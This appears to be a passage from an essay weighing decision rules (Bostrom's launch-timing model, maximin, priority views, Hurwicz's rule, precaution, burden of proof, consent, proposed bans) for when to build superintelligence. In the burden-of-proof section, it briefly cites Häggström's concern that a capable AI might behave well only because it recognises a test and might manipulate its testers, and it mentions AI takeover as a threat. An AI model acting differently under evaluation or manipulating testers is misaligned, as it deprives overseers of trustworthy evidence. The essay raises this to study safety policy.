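People can also reduce the danger by spending more on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on a typical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. His main calculation assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1% and that spending could remove half of it. Under those assumptions, it supports spending 15.8% of national income on safety every year for that decade. Across many combinations of assumptions, the justified spending averages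 more than 8% of national income, and in most of them it is at least 1%. These figures count only people now alive. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The person-affecting view is therefore a poor reason to neglect safety. In Bostrom's undiscounted timing model, if the risk starts at 20%, everyone's life expectancy would be about 150 years longer if research removed 50% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10%. People would wait 2.6 years instead of eight months to launch the AI, but the risk at launch would be 3% instead of 19%.

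### Doubts about the model's assumptions

The timing model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. At its constant annual death rate of 2.5%, 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first year. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people are decades from old age. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the next few years. With realistic death rates and no discounting, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 10 years instead of eight months. The 1.3-year pause for a finished system with a 20% risk is less affected, because waiting longer would achieve so little.

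The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. One reader of the paper suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would, in which case average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, too little to justify any serious risk. But if one person in ten received the treatments, the break-even risk would still be 77% by this arithmetic, although the other nine would be risking their lives without any benefit to themselves.

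People might also get longer lives without superintelligence. If there were a 50% chance of this for everyone now alive, average life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years and the break-even risk would fall to 49%. A 10% chance would lower it only to 87%. Bostrom finds that if death rates fell this far before the launch, the best pause for a finished system with a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

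A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of a breakthrough in longevity medicine, or in preserving people after death so that doctors might later revive them, though it could change his conclusion. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought progress had been slow so far, but that AI systems weaker than superintelligence might speed it up. The complaint still seems fair, since the value of rushing depends on how much sooner the therapies would arrive with superintelligence than without it.

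Finally, the worst possible failure in the model is immediate death. Another reader thought it more likely that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to lives that were as bad as the lives after a success would be good, and just as long, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 65%. This possibility matters even more to someone following maximin, because it makes the worst outcome of building AI worse than extinction.

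### Doubts about its ethics

Some people think the model counts the wrong things, and better medical forecasts wouldn't resolve that objection. The most obvious omission is future generations, and even a little concern for them changes the result considerably. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 to about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 6%. Most parents would probably consider that a small sacrifice for their descendants.

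Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones finds that someone who gives them great weight might accept an extinction risk above 90% if AI would halve death rates, because every later generation would live longer too. But in his model, people who turn AI down never get those longer lives. If they could build a safer system 50 years later, nearly all future generations would still benefit, and Bostrom's 2003 argument would apply.

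Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of people who die when superintelligence arrives. A reader pointed out that killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would then raise average remaining life from 40 years to 0.03 × 1,400 = 42. Almost everyone would consider that monstrous, yet in the simple model it is as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The reader added that the 97% chance of extinction is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it risks leaving no one to rebuild.

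Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include other considerations. He also said that there may be a moral difference between actively killing people and allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Neither reply fully answers the objection. The break-even figure is still about 61% after accounting for discounting, better lives and the declining value of extra years, so the same arithmetic would support killing three people in five. And a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone is doing much more than allowing progress. Jones admits a similar weakness in his own models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse.

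Häggström's complaint in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) is mainly about who decides. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a serious problem for the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be committing assault even if the operation improved the patient's chances. Bostrom told another critic that one can work out what serves people's interests without settling who should decide. That is true, but it means a favourable calculation doesn't give anyone permission to launch.

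Häggström also thinks most people's preferences are quite different from those in the model. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey, and people with a fatal illness might answer differently. But if he is right, launching for people's own good would be an extreme form of paternalism.

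Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom clearly states the limits of his analysis and says that it doesn't by itself support any policy. But he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count. Häggström is right that policymakers could easily remember the analogy and forget the condition.

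### What a defender of maximin can say

A defender of maximin could point out that the rule does count the harm of delay once safety is no longer in question. If a five-year pause and a ten-year pause would both make AI completely safe, the present generation does worse under the longer one, so maximin favours the shorter. It ignores the benefits of speed only when speed makes the worst outcome worse. Bostrom later argues that priority for the worse off favours an earlier launch. This raises a separate difficulty, because it concerns who is worst off rather than how to deal with uncertainty.

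The defender could add that Bostrom's method needs numbers nobody has. If the risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it each year, the best delay is zero for someone who doesn't discount the future and 29 years for someone who discounts it by 3% a year. Rawls thought maximin was most reasonable when probabilities were unreliable, and here neither the size of the danger nor the speed of safety research is known. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a precise launch date, but a weaker reason to ignore the deaths caused by waiting, which are among the few things in the argument that people can measure.

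Rawls's condition that people care little about further gains is much harder to meet. If superintelligence could end ageing, an ordinary lifespan in a just society might no longer seem satisfactory, though a defender might say it is, since nobody has ever had anything better. Similarly, people used to lose children to smallpox in otherwise well-run societies, and hardly anyone would have called that satisfactory once a vaccine was available.

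Harsanyi's objection that maximin treats tiny dangers like large ones is especially serious here. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths among people now alive, yet plain maximin would favour letting 62 million people die every year to avoid it. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic avoids this result, but a defender of maximin must still decide how small a threat must be to accept it.

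Counting lives gives a rough answer that doesn't depend on future generations or 1,400-year lifespans. Even if AI would prevent every ordinary death, 0.8% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay, so the delay would save more of them than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, further delay saves lives on balance for about nine years. But if the sceptical forecasters are right that the risk is only 0.12%, eliminating it would save about 10 million expected lives, roughly the number of ordinary deaths in eight weeks.

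## When the worst off are people now alive

A ten-year delay in building advanced AI would harm most healthy teenagers very little, but many people in their eighties would die before it ended. If justice gives priority to the worst off, and the worst off include the people with the least time left, that may be a reason to build it sooner.

### Less to lose and less time to wait

Bostrom's main model for timing the launch of advanced AI treats everyone alike, but he also considers the priority view, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, because they have fewer years left or harder lives. The old and the sick also have less time to wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom concludes that on the priority view, the best launch date is probably earlier than his main model suggests.

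Suppose a successful AI adds 20 years to everyone's life and a failed one kills everyone immediately. If the risk of failure is *x*, someone with *r* years left gains expected years of life when (1 − *x*)(*r* + 20) > *r*, or *x* < 20/(*r* + 20).

| Years left without AI | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 8 | 71% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 25% |

The possibility of waiting divides people further. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would fall to 5% after ten years of safety research. The person with 8 years left can expect 22.4 years if the launch happens now but only 8 if it happens in ten years, when the treatments would come too late. The person with 60 years left can expect 64 years from launching now and 76.5 from waiting. Both would rather launch now than never, but only the person with 60 years left would rather wait ten years than launch now.

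People whose lives are hard might gain better lives as well as extra years. If success made life twice as good and 20 years longer, Bostrom's break-even risk for someone with 40 years left would rise from 33% to 67%.

### Four ways to compare lifespans

Bostrom considers four ways to decide who is worse off in length of life. The first three count the years people have left, the years they have already lived, and their total years. The fourth treats a life as complete at about seventy, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living longer adds little. The table applies these measures to a 78-year-old with 8 years left and a 30-year-old with 60 years left.

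| Measure | 78-year-old | 30-year-old | Who is worse off | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left | 8 | 60 | The 78-year-old | Earlier |
| Years already had | 78 | 30 | The 30-year-old | Later |
| Total years | 86 | 90 | The 78-year-old, slightly | Earlier |
| Years still needed to reach 70 | 0 | 40 | The 30-year-old | Later |

Bostrom rejects counting the years people have already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that having had less life so far gives the 10-year-old a stronger claim to the dose. He thinks their claims are equal or, if anything, that the 20-year-old's is stronger because death is closer.

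This example is convincing, but it doesn't show that age is irrelevant. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) discusses a drug that would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. Many people would give it to the 20-year-old, who would otherwise die 50 years younger. Counting each person's total years of life explains both reactions, since Bostrom's two patients would both die at 30 without the therapy.

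It is less clear whether the old or the young have shorter total lives. Bostrom extends recent trends in rich countries and finds that people of about 80 would have the shortest lives. Centenarians have already lived longer than that, and children will benefit from decades of medical progress. On this measure, priority for the worst off therefore favours speed in rich countries. But many babies in poor countries die young, and Bostrom doesn't think the overall effect is obvious.

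Adler and colleagues reach a different result because their model leaves out medical progress. A younger and an older person with the same income face the same dangers at each age, but the older person has already survived many of them. A 70-year-old is certain of at least 70 years, while a 20-year-old might die at 25. The younger person therefore has lower expected lifetime well-being, and the priority view gives more weight to reducing that person's risk of death even when the expected gains are equal. Ferranna, Hammitt and Adler likewise count the young among the worst off when they compare whole lives.

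Which of these is right depends on how quickly medicine would improve without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary research will end ageing in 30 years, so the 78-year-old will die at 86 and the 30-year-old will live to 200. Bostrom treats this possibility as a further reason for speed, because the people who just miss the breakthrough would be so much worse off than everyone else. This strengthens the older person's claim to priority, but it also means that hurrying puts far more at risk for the younger one, who would lose 170 years instead of 60 if the launch failed.

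A 10-year-old who will die of cancer at 12 is badly off by all four measures. That child has had little life, has little left, and will die 58 years short of seventy. The best case for speed on behalf of the worst off may therefore concern sick children, because their claims don't depend on how one compares a healthy young person with an old one.

### If seventy years are enough

The full-cup measure affects how much AI is worth as well as who counts as worse off. In the example, the 30-year-old's extra 20 years would come between the ages of 90 and 110, so on this view they add nothing. A failure would still take away the 40 years before seventy, so the highest risk worth taking for that person falls from 25% to zero. The 78-year-old could accept a 71% risk when every year counted, but on this view neither gains nor loses anything from a longer or shorter life.

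Including illness changes this only a little. If the 30-year-old had a 10% chance of dying at 50 and a successful AI would prevent that, launching would be worthwhile if the risk were below 5%. AI might also improve the years before seventy. Still, Bostrom accepts that the full-cup view would significantly delay the best launch date, because the people with the most to lose would also have the strongest claim to protection.

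Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that people undervalue long lives because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and failing health. A superintelligence that restored youthful health would remove much of the reason for thinking that seventy years are enough. Even now, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

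These are good reasons to think that years after seventy can be valuable, but they don't refute the "fair innings" view that everyone should have a chance at a normal lifespan before others receive more. Someone can agree that a 78-year-old would greatly enjoy another 20 years and still think it unfair to risk a child's first 70 years to provide them. Bostrom points out that a fair innings would presumably get longer if living to 500 became normal. That may matter after a successful launch, but nobody lives that long yet.

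### Some priority or absolute priority

Bostrom's argument uses the priority view, which is much less strict than maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates the priority view with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent with one sick child and one healthy child can move to the city, where the sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb that would suit the healthy child better. In Derek Parfit's version, the healthy child would have a well-being of 20 and the sick child 10 in the city, compared with 25 and 9 in the suburb.

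Maximin selects the city because the sick child's welfare would be 10 there and 9 in the suburb. It would still do so if the healthy child's welfare in the suburb were 1,000. On the priority view, the answer depends on how much extra weight the sick child receives. If one adds the square roots of the children's welfare, the suburb scores 8 and the city about 7.6, so a parent who gives the sick child some priority might still choose the suburb, though a strong enough priority would favour the city.

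When maximin is applied to the whole lives of individuals, it gives no basis for choosing between AI policies. Some newborn babies will die within hours whatever anyone decides. One of them is the worst-off person under every policy, so all the policies tie.

Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst lives. The table gives the age at which each of four people would die.

| Outcome | Newborn | Sick child, now 5 | Adult, now 30 | Adult, now 78 |
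|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds | 0 | 90 | 110 | 106 |
| No advanced AI | 0 | 7 | 90 | 86 |
| AI fails | 0 | 5 | 30 | 78 |

A failure ranks last because the second-shortest life ends at 5 instead of 7. In the real world the difference would be much larger, because a catastrophe would cut short billions of lives, including those of all the healthy babies now alive, and so greatly increase the number of very short lives. Someone who judged each option by its worst outcome, and ranked outcomes by leximin, would therefore reject the launch.

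This result assumes that only people now alive count. If future people also count but the loss of their existence does not, extinction can again seem good for the worst off, as it did in the comparison of whole generations.

Absolute priority also has an unpleasant implication when nothing is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of people with a serious chronic illness, one of whom also gets headaches. A pill can either cure everyone else or stop this person's headaches from becoming slightly worse. Leximin requires giving the pill to the person with headaches, however many others it could cure. Few people who want to help the worst off would accept that.

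### Prospects before the launch and lives after it

Anyone who gives priority to the worst off must decide whether to judge people's prospects before an uncertain event or their actual lives after it. Suppose two patients need the same medicine and a hospital has one dose. If the doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets it, both patients have the same prospects, but one will go without. For costs, *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) distinguishes the largest expected cost from the expected largest cost. If going without the medicine costs a patient 1, the coin toss has a largest expected cost of 0.5 and an expected largest cost of 1.

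In the four-person example, this choice can reverse leximin's ranking of the options. If we compare prospects, the newborn is worst off but has the same prospects either way, so the ranking depends on the next worst off, the sick child. The child's expected total is 90 − 85*x* years with a launch and 7 without one, so launching ranks higher at any risk below about 97.6%. If we compare worst outcomes instead, not launching ranks higher at any risk above zero.

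The priority view gives less extreme results, but it still matters whether one applies the square root to each person's expected years or to their years in each outcome before averaging. The table shows the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching, counting only the 30-year-old and the 78-year-old and assuming again that success adds 20 years.

| How the chooser combines the two people's interests | Using years left | Using total years |
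|---|---|---|
| No priority, just adding the years | 37% | 37% |
| Priority, judged by prospects | 45% | 37% |
| Priority, judged by outcomes | 26% | 31% |

Giving priority to the worse off supports a noticeably riskier launch only if one counts the years people have left and judges by their prospects. If one judges by outcomes instead, it makes the chooser more cautious on both measures. For example, at a 30% risk, someone who counts years left would launch if they judged by people's prospects but refuse if they judged by the possible outcomes.

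Averaging hides how badly things might turn out. A 70% chance of 80 more years and a 30% chance of none gives the 30-year-old 56 expected years, but the actual result will be either 80 years or none. A chooser who gives priority to badly-off people will count the second outcome, in which the launch fails, heavily.

Both methods have difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between giving two people 50 each for certain and a gamble that leaves one at 80 and the other at 20, with each equally likely to be the one at 80. Each person's expected welfare is 50 either way, so judging by prospects makes the options equal, even though the certain option always leads to the outcome that is better on the priority view. Judging by outcomes favours the certain option, but it would still do so if both people received slightly less than 50, so it can favour an option that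 worsens everyone's prospects.

No version of the priority view avoids both problems if a person's prospects are just their expected welfare. Those who care most about what each individual would choose for themselves have a reason to judge prospects, while those who care about the lives people end up living have a reason to judge outcomes. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports the economist Charles Manski's observation that democracies usually understand equal treatment in terms of what actually happens to people. Randomised medical trials are one exception, but modern medical ethics allows them only when nobody knows in advance which treatment is better. Bostrom's argument from the worse off starts from people's prospects and would be considerably weaker if it started from outcomes.

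### Whether the poor would share the benefits

The argument from the worse off, like the main timing model, assumes that everyone would receive the treatments. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Bostrom notes that the gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but poor people still seem likely to die sooner. He treats this as a reason for speed. He sets aside most questions about who would benefit, though he acknowledges that the leading country and the people who build the AI might gain more than others.

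This omission matters a great deal when the expected gains are modest. Suppose a poor person has 35 years left and a 10% chance of receiving a treatment that adds 20 years. A successful launch adds only two years on average, so the highest risk worth taking is 2/37, or about 5%. For a rich person who has 45 years left and is sure to receive the treatment, it is 20/65, or about 31%. At a 20% risk, hurrying would serve the rich person's interests but harm those of the poor person, who is worse off.

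Many people in poor countries already die of preventable diseases, so new treatments may not reach them quickly. If the treatments were cheap and AI also ended poverty, the poor could gain more than anyone. A government that wants to speed up AI development for their sake should therefore have a credible plan for distributing the benefits.

Common methods of valuing lives could make this problem worse. Governments often value safety by how much people would pay for it, and Adler and colleagues find that this value rises steeply with income. Under the priority view, the value of safety stays flat or falls as income rises. Setting a launch date by willingness to pay would give the rich more influence over it, even if supporters justified the date by the needs of the poor.

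### Imposing the gamble on others

Consent becomes a bigger problem when one group wants the gamble and another doesn't. A hospital can limit a dangerous operation to patients who volunteer, but nobody can launch a superintelligence that endangers only volunteers. If a 78-year-old accepts a 60% risk of death in the hope of 20 more years, a healthy 30-year-old has to face the same risk.

The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for such a gamble. Häggström recounts that physicists considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They reported that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead without the consent of the people it might have killed.

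Häggström acknowledges that requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because almost no large project could proceed if each person had a veto. A veto would also make it harder to restrain AI development, since people with fatal illnesses could refuse to give up treatments that might save them. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

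People might not vote according to their own life expectancy. Bostrom observes that a grandparent may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want an earlier one to save a parent. He expects these concerns to roughly cancel out, with perhaps a slight shift towards waiting if the interests of the old receive extra weight. Häggström objects that this leaves out voters' concern for future generations.

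Even an informed majority might treat a minority unfairly. In the example where AI adds 20 years, launching at a 30% risk improves the prospects of anyone with fewer than about 47 years left, which includes most adults. If adults voted in their own interest, they could approve the launch by a large margin, even though it would worsen the prospects of most healthy children, who have the most years to lose and cannot vote.

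## Rules that restrain AI development without forbidding it

Maximin would rule out a launch whether the risk of killing everyone was 30% or one in a billion, while expected value could permit it in both cases. Several rules fall between these two, and most allow advanced AI under some conditions and require restraint under others.

### Hurwicz's rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that considers both the worst and the best outcome of each option. The chooser picks a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome, gives the remaining weight to the best, and selects the option with the highest total. A weight of 1 gives maximin and a weight of 0 gives maximax. For the present generation in the worked example, the options score:

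- Build now: 10*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 80*w*
- Delay: 30*w* + 65(1 − *w*) = 65 − 35*w*
- Never build: 60

Building now scores higher than never building when *w* is below 37.5%. Delay never scores highest, because it beats never building only when *w* is below about 14%, and at those weights building now scores higher still, at more than 78.

Expected value had the same 37.5% threshold, because with only two outcomes the weight is used in the calculation just as the probability of failure is. But evidence can show that a probability is wrong, whereas the weight only expresses how cautious the chooser wants to be. If researchers made failure a thousand times less likely, expected value would move strongly towards building, but the answer from Hurwicz's rule wouldn't change as long as failure remained possible.

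The rule needs no probabilities, but it does require a measure of how far apart the outcomes are, whereas maximin requires only their order. An obvious objection is that nobody can say what the weight should be. Weights of 30% and 45% both sound moderately cautious, yet they lead to opposite decisions about AI. Using the same weight for different decisions can also give strange results. With a weight of 35%, the commuter choosing between a 50-minute train and a drive of 30 or 90 minutes would count the drive as 51 minutes and take the train, but would score building AI now at 62 and go ahead with it.

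Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose one AI system fails in nine of ten scenarios and another fails in only one. If success is equally good for both and failure equally bad, the rule ranks them equally. And if the table includes the pandemic that only a safe AI could stop, never building scores 60 − 50*w*, which is lower than the 90 − 80*w* for building now at every weight below 1. Including even a very unlikely pandemic would therefore lead all but the most cautious chooser to build now.

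How much restraint the rule supports depends mostly on the values in the table. A catastrophe might be 100 times as bad as safe AI is good, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. If so, anyone who gives the worst case a weight above about 1% should choose never to build.

### Minimax regret

Another rule, minimax regret, counts what people lose by being too cautious. It compares each option's outcome with the best one available in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

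| Option | Regret if AI is safe | Regret if AI fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Delay | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Never build | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax regret ranks building now last and ties delay with never building. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether this rule is precautionary. Chisholm and Clarke prefer it to maximin because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson replies that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes, which minimax regret sometimes fails to do. In his example, scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save a dying lake, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours adding it, even though this risks the worst outcome, in which the lake dies and the animals are harmed too.

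A more serious problem is that the choice between two options can depend on a third. Suppose that failure after a delay left the present generation at 31 instead of 30. Delay's largest regret would fall to 29, so the rule would select it. If a government following the rule then banned building now, an option it had already rejected, the best available result with safe AI would fall from 90 to 65. Never building would then have a largest regret of only 5, so the rule would select it instead of delay.

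This breaks a standard condition, described in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024), that acceptable options should stay acceptable when others are removed. This matters in practice because people disagree about which options governments have. Someone who thinks racing ahead is still possible may favour delay, while someone who has ruled it out favours a ban.

### Enough for everyone, then gains

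Applied across generations, a sufficiency rule first rejects any option that might leave a generation below a decent minimum, then selects the remaining option with the highest expected value. Peterson proposed a version of the first step in 2003, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His rule excludes every option with any chance of an outcome below some fixed level and leaves the choice among the others open.

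If the minimum is 55, the level assumed earlier to be enough for just institutions, the rule excludes both building now and delaying, because failure would leave the present generation at 10 or 30. It allows only never building. This result doesn't depend on whether a generation that never exists falls below the minimum, because failure would already put the present one below it.

So far this is as strict as maximin, and the possible pandemic would eliminate every option. The rule becomes more useful if it ignores small enough chances. Suppose society accepts at most a 1% chance of falling below 55. If building now carries a 20% risk, the rule forbids it. If a few years of research would cut the risk to 0.5%, the rule allows the delay, which is worth about 64.8 and so beats never building. The rule therefore requires a pause for as long as the danger exceeds 1% and then favours going ahead.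 But it makes no exception for larger benefits. At a 20% risk, it would still forbid building if safe AI were worth 10,000.

This version requires less information than calculating expected value does. Judging whether the risk is above or below 1% is easier than estimating it exactly. But the experts disagree even about that, since the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the concerned experts' estimate of 20% lie on opposite sides of the limit.

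The minimum is also hard to set without being arbitrary. If it were 62 instead of 55, never building AI would leave both generations below it for certain, and only AI could lift them above it. A slightly higher standard for a decent life would therefore turn an argument for restraint into an argument for gambling. Someone who thinks many people already live below a decent minimum could argue for that gamble today. The mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion avoids such a sharp cut-off by giving the lowest level extra weight instead of absolute priority, but somebody has to choose that weight too.

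A precautionary rule needs something like the second step of the sufficiency rule. Peterson's incoherence theorem relied on fairly strong assumptions about probabilities and values, but Stewart proves a similar result with much weaker ones. For example, two AI projects might have the same chance of causing extinction, while one has a better chance of curing cancer. A rule based only on the chance of catastrophe makes both acceptable, but almost anyone would say that the project more likely to produce the cure is the only reasonable choice. This conflict remains when the exact probabilities are unknown, but letting the benefits decide when the dangers are equal removes it, at least in this case.

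### Steel's tests

Under Steel's version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he also requires proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not also recommend against its own remedy, and efficiency means choosing the least costly remedy that passes this test. To apply the principle, people choose a safety target and then use the weakest standard of evidence that doesn't lead to a contradiction.

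Suppose the target is to avoid any catastrophe that kills most people. If a bare possibility counts as evidence, the principle forbids both AI and a ban on it, as Manson objected. People then have to raise the standard of evidence, perhaps to a credible explanation with some supporting evidence. An AI takeover plausibly meets this standard. It is much harder to explain how a two-year pause agreed between governments would kill most people, so the principle allows the pause. It would not allow a ban that countries enforced by bombing each other's data centres. If a two-year pause and a ten-year pause both met the target, efficiency would favour the two-year one.

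Steel's tests therefore support a pause or a conditional ban much more readily than a permanent ban, because the longer a ban lasts, the more credible it becomes that humanity will face a danger it needs AI to deal with. Applying the tests requires judging which threats have enough evidence behind them and estimating the drawbacks of each remedy, but it doesn't require exact probabilities.

The safety target can be criticized as arbitrary, since the tests don't determine whether to aim for a risk of one in 100 or one in a million. The consistency test also depends on the quality of the evidence, which is different from the size of the danger. Historians and generals understand how wars start far better than anyone understands how an AI might take over. Any standard of evidence strict enough to exclude a war over enforcement might therefore also exclude an AI takeover, even if the war were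 much less likely.

In Alan Randall's version, a precaution should protect people and also produce evidence about the threat, and he would accept weaker grounds for a precaution that is likely to do so. On this view, a pause during which researchers study existing AI systems needs less justification than a ban that closes the laboratories where they would do this work.

### Who has to prove what

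Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe, and neither the concerned experts nor the sceptics can prove their case. Development continues if critics must show that the risk is above 1%, but stops if developers must show that it is below 1%. The burden of proof therefore decides what happens while the evidence is inconclusive, which for AI could be a long time.

Such a rule, like Sachs's version, need not demand certainty. It also affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks, because a company has a reason not to investigate its own products if they count as safe until someone proves otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof. Critics would first have to offer some evidence of serious harm, and developers would then have to supply information about their product. Under this rule, a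 critic could not block a spelling checker just by imagining that it might cause a catastrophe.

Häggström accepts that others may dispute his double-digit estimate of the extinction risk, but he thinks developers should have to show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. In his view, they have completely failed to do so, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't change that.

No finite set of tests covers every situation that may arise when a system is in use. Even if tests were a perfect sample of real situations, a developer would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. Häggström also points out that a capable system might behave well only because it recognises a test, so developers could rely on the results only if they already trusted the system. Testers have to use the system, so they would be the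 first people it could manipulate if it were dangerously good at manipulating people.

These are strong objections to relying on tests alone, but they make it unclear how any developer could meet the burden. If nobody can, Häggström's rule amounts to a ban until someone invents a better method, which he would probably accept. A regulator who wanted a usable standard could borrow a practice from toxicology, where scientists take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and usually divide it by 100 to allow for what they don't know about humans. A developer might similarly have to show an estimated risk 100 times smaller than the legal limit. But the factor of 100 would be a guess for AI, and it is smaller than the 170-fold gap between the two groups of forecasters.

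Putting the burden of proof on developers also treats the present situation as the safe default. A patient who is dying now might ask why the government doesn't have to prove that a pause's benefits outweigh its harms. Companies know more about their systems than the government does, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence, but it doesn't show that waiting is harmless.

### Consent

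A requirement to prove safety is separate from a requirement to get permission. A surgeon with an excellent record still needs the patient's consent, and Häggström considers whether AI companies should need the consent of everyone whose life they put at risk.

Because nobody could opt out of a superintelligence, the only way to respect one person's refusal would be to stop the project for everybody. If one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would also have halted the progress that made people rich. Weakening the requirement doesn't help much. He cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it leaves people "without the right to opt out".

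Häggström wants democratic consent instead, and one of his reasons would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. A successful superintelligence would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it would be unjust for a few companies to impose that on everyone. On this view, a developer that met the burden of proof would still need the public's consent.

Applying a rule based on democratic consent requires finding out what informed voters want and deciding who votes. American voters could approve a system that endangers people in Kenya, who would have had no say. Häggström hopes for regulation in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and for binding international agreements soon afterwards.

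### The bans that people have proposed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urge nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI. As Bostrom describes it, a treaty with no end date would ban both the computing infrastructure behind such AI and research into better algorithms. But Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help manage it.

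Maximin would justify this ban if a world without superintelligence contained no comparable danger. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need maximin, because they regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. At a risk of 99%, a launch would also lower expected value in Bostrom's simplest model, where the break-even risk was 97%. Someone who puts the danger at 5% needs a different argument for the same ban, such as one based on the enormous loss of future generations. That person should also worry more that the ban has no end date, which would be hard to reconcile with Steel's tests.

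*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. The treaty fits a burden-of-proof rule with a very demanding standard. It also fits Gardiner's condition that people should lose little from restraint, because they could keep using current AI that is safe.

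In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The first condition is a burden of proof and the second is a form of democratic consent, so the statement closely matches Häggström's position. It doesn't define "broad" or "strong". If broad consensus meant that 95% of experts agreed, a small minority of pessimists could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, while requiring only a simple majority would be a much weaker safeguard.

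*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills to restrain AI in the United States and Britain. The American bill, which Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

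The pause fits a burden-of-proof rule, since developers could resume once they passed the agency's review. The ban is closer to maximin, because no amount of evidence would lift it. The ban's definition covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could plausibly include some AI that people already use. A government might then have to destroy useful systems to comply with a law aimed at much more powerful ones.

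### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

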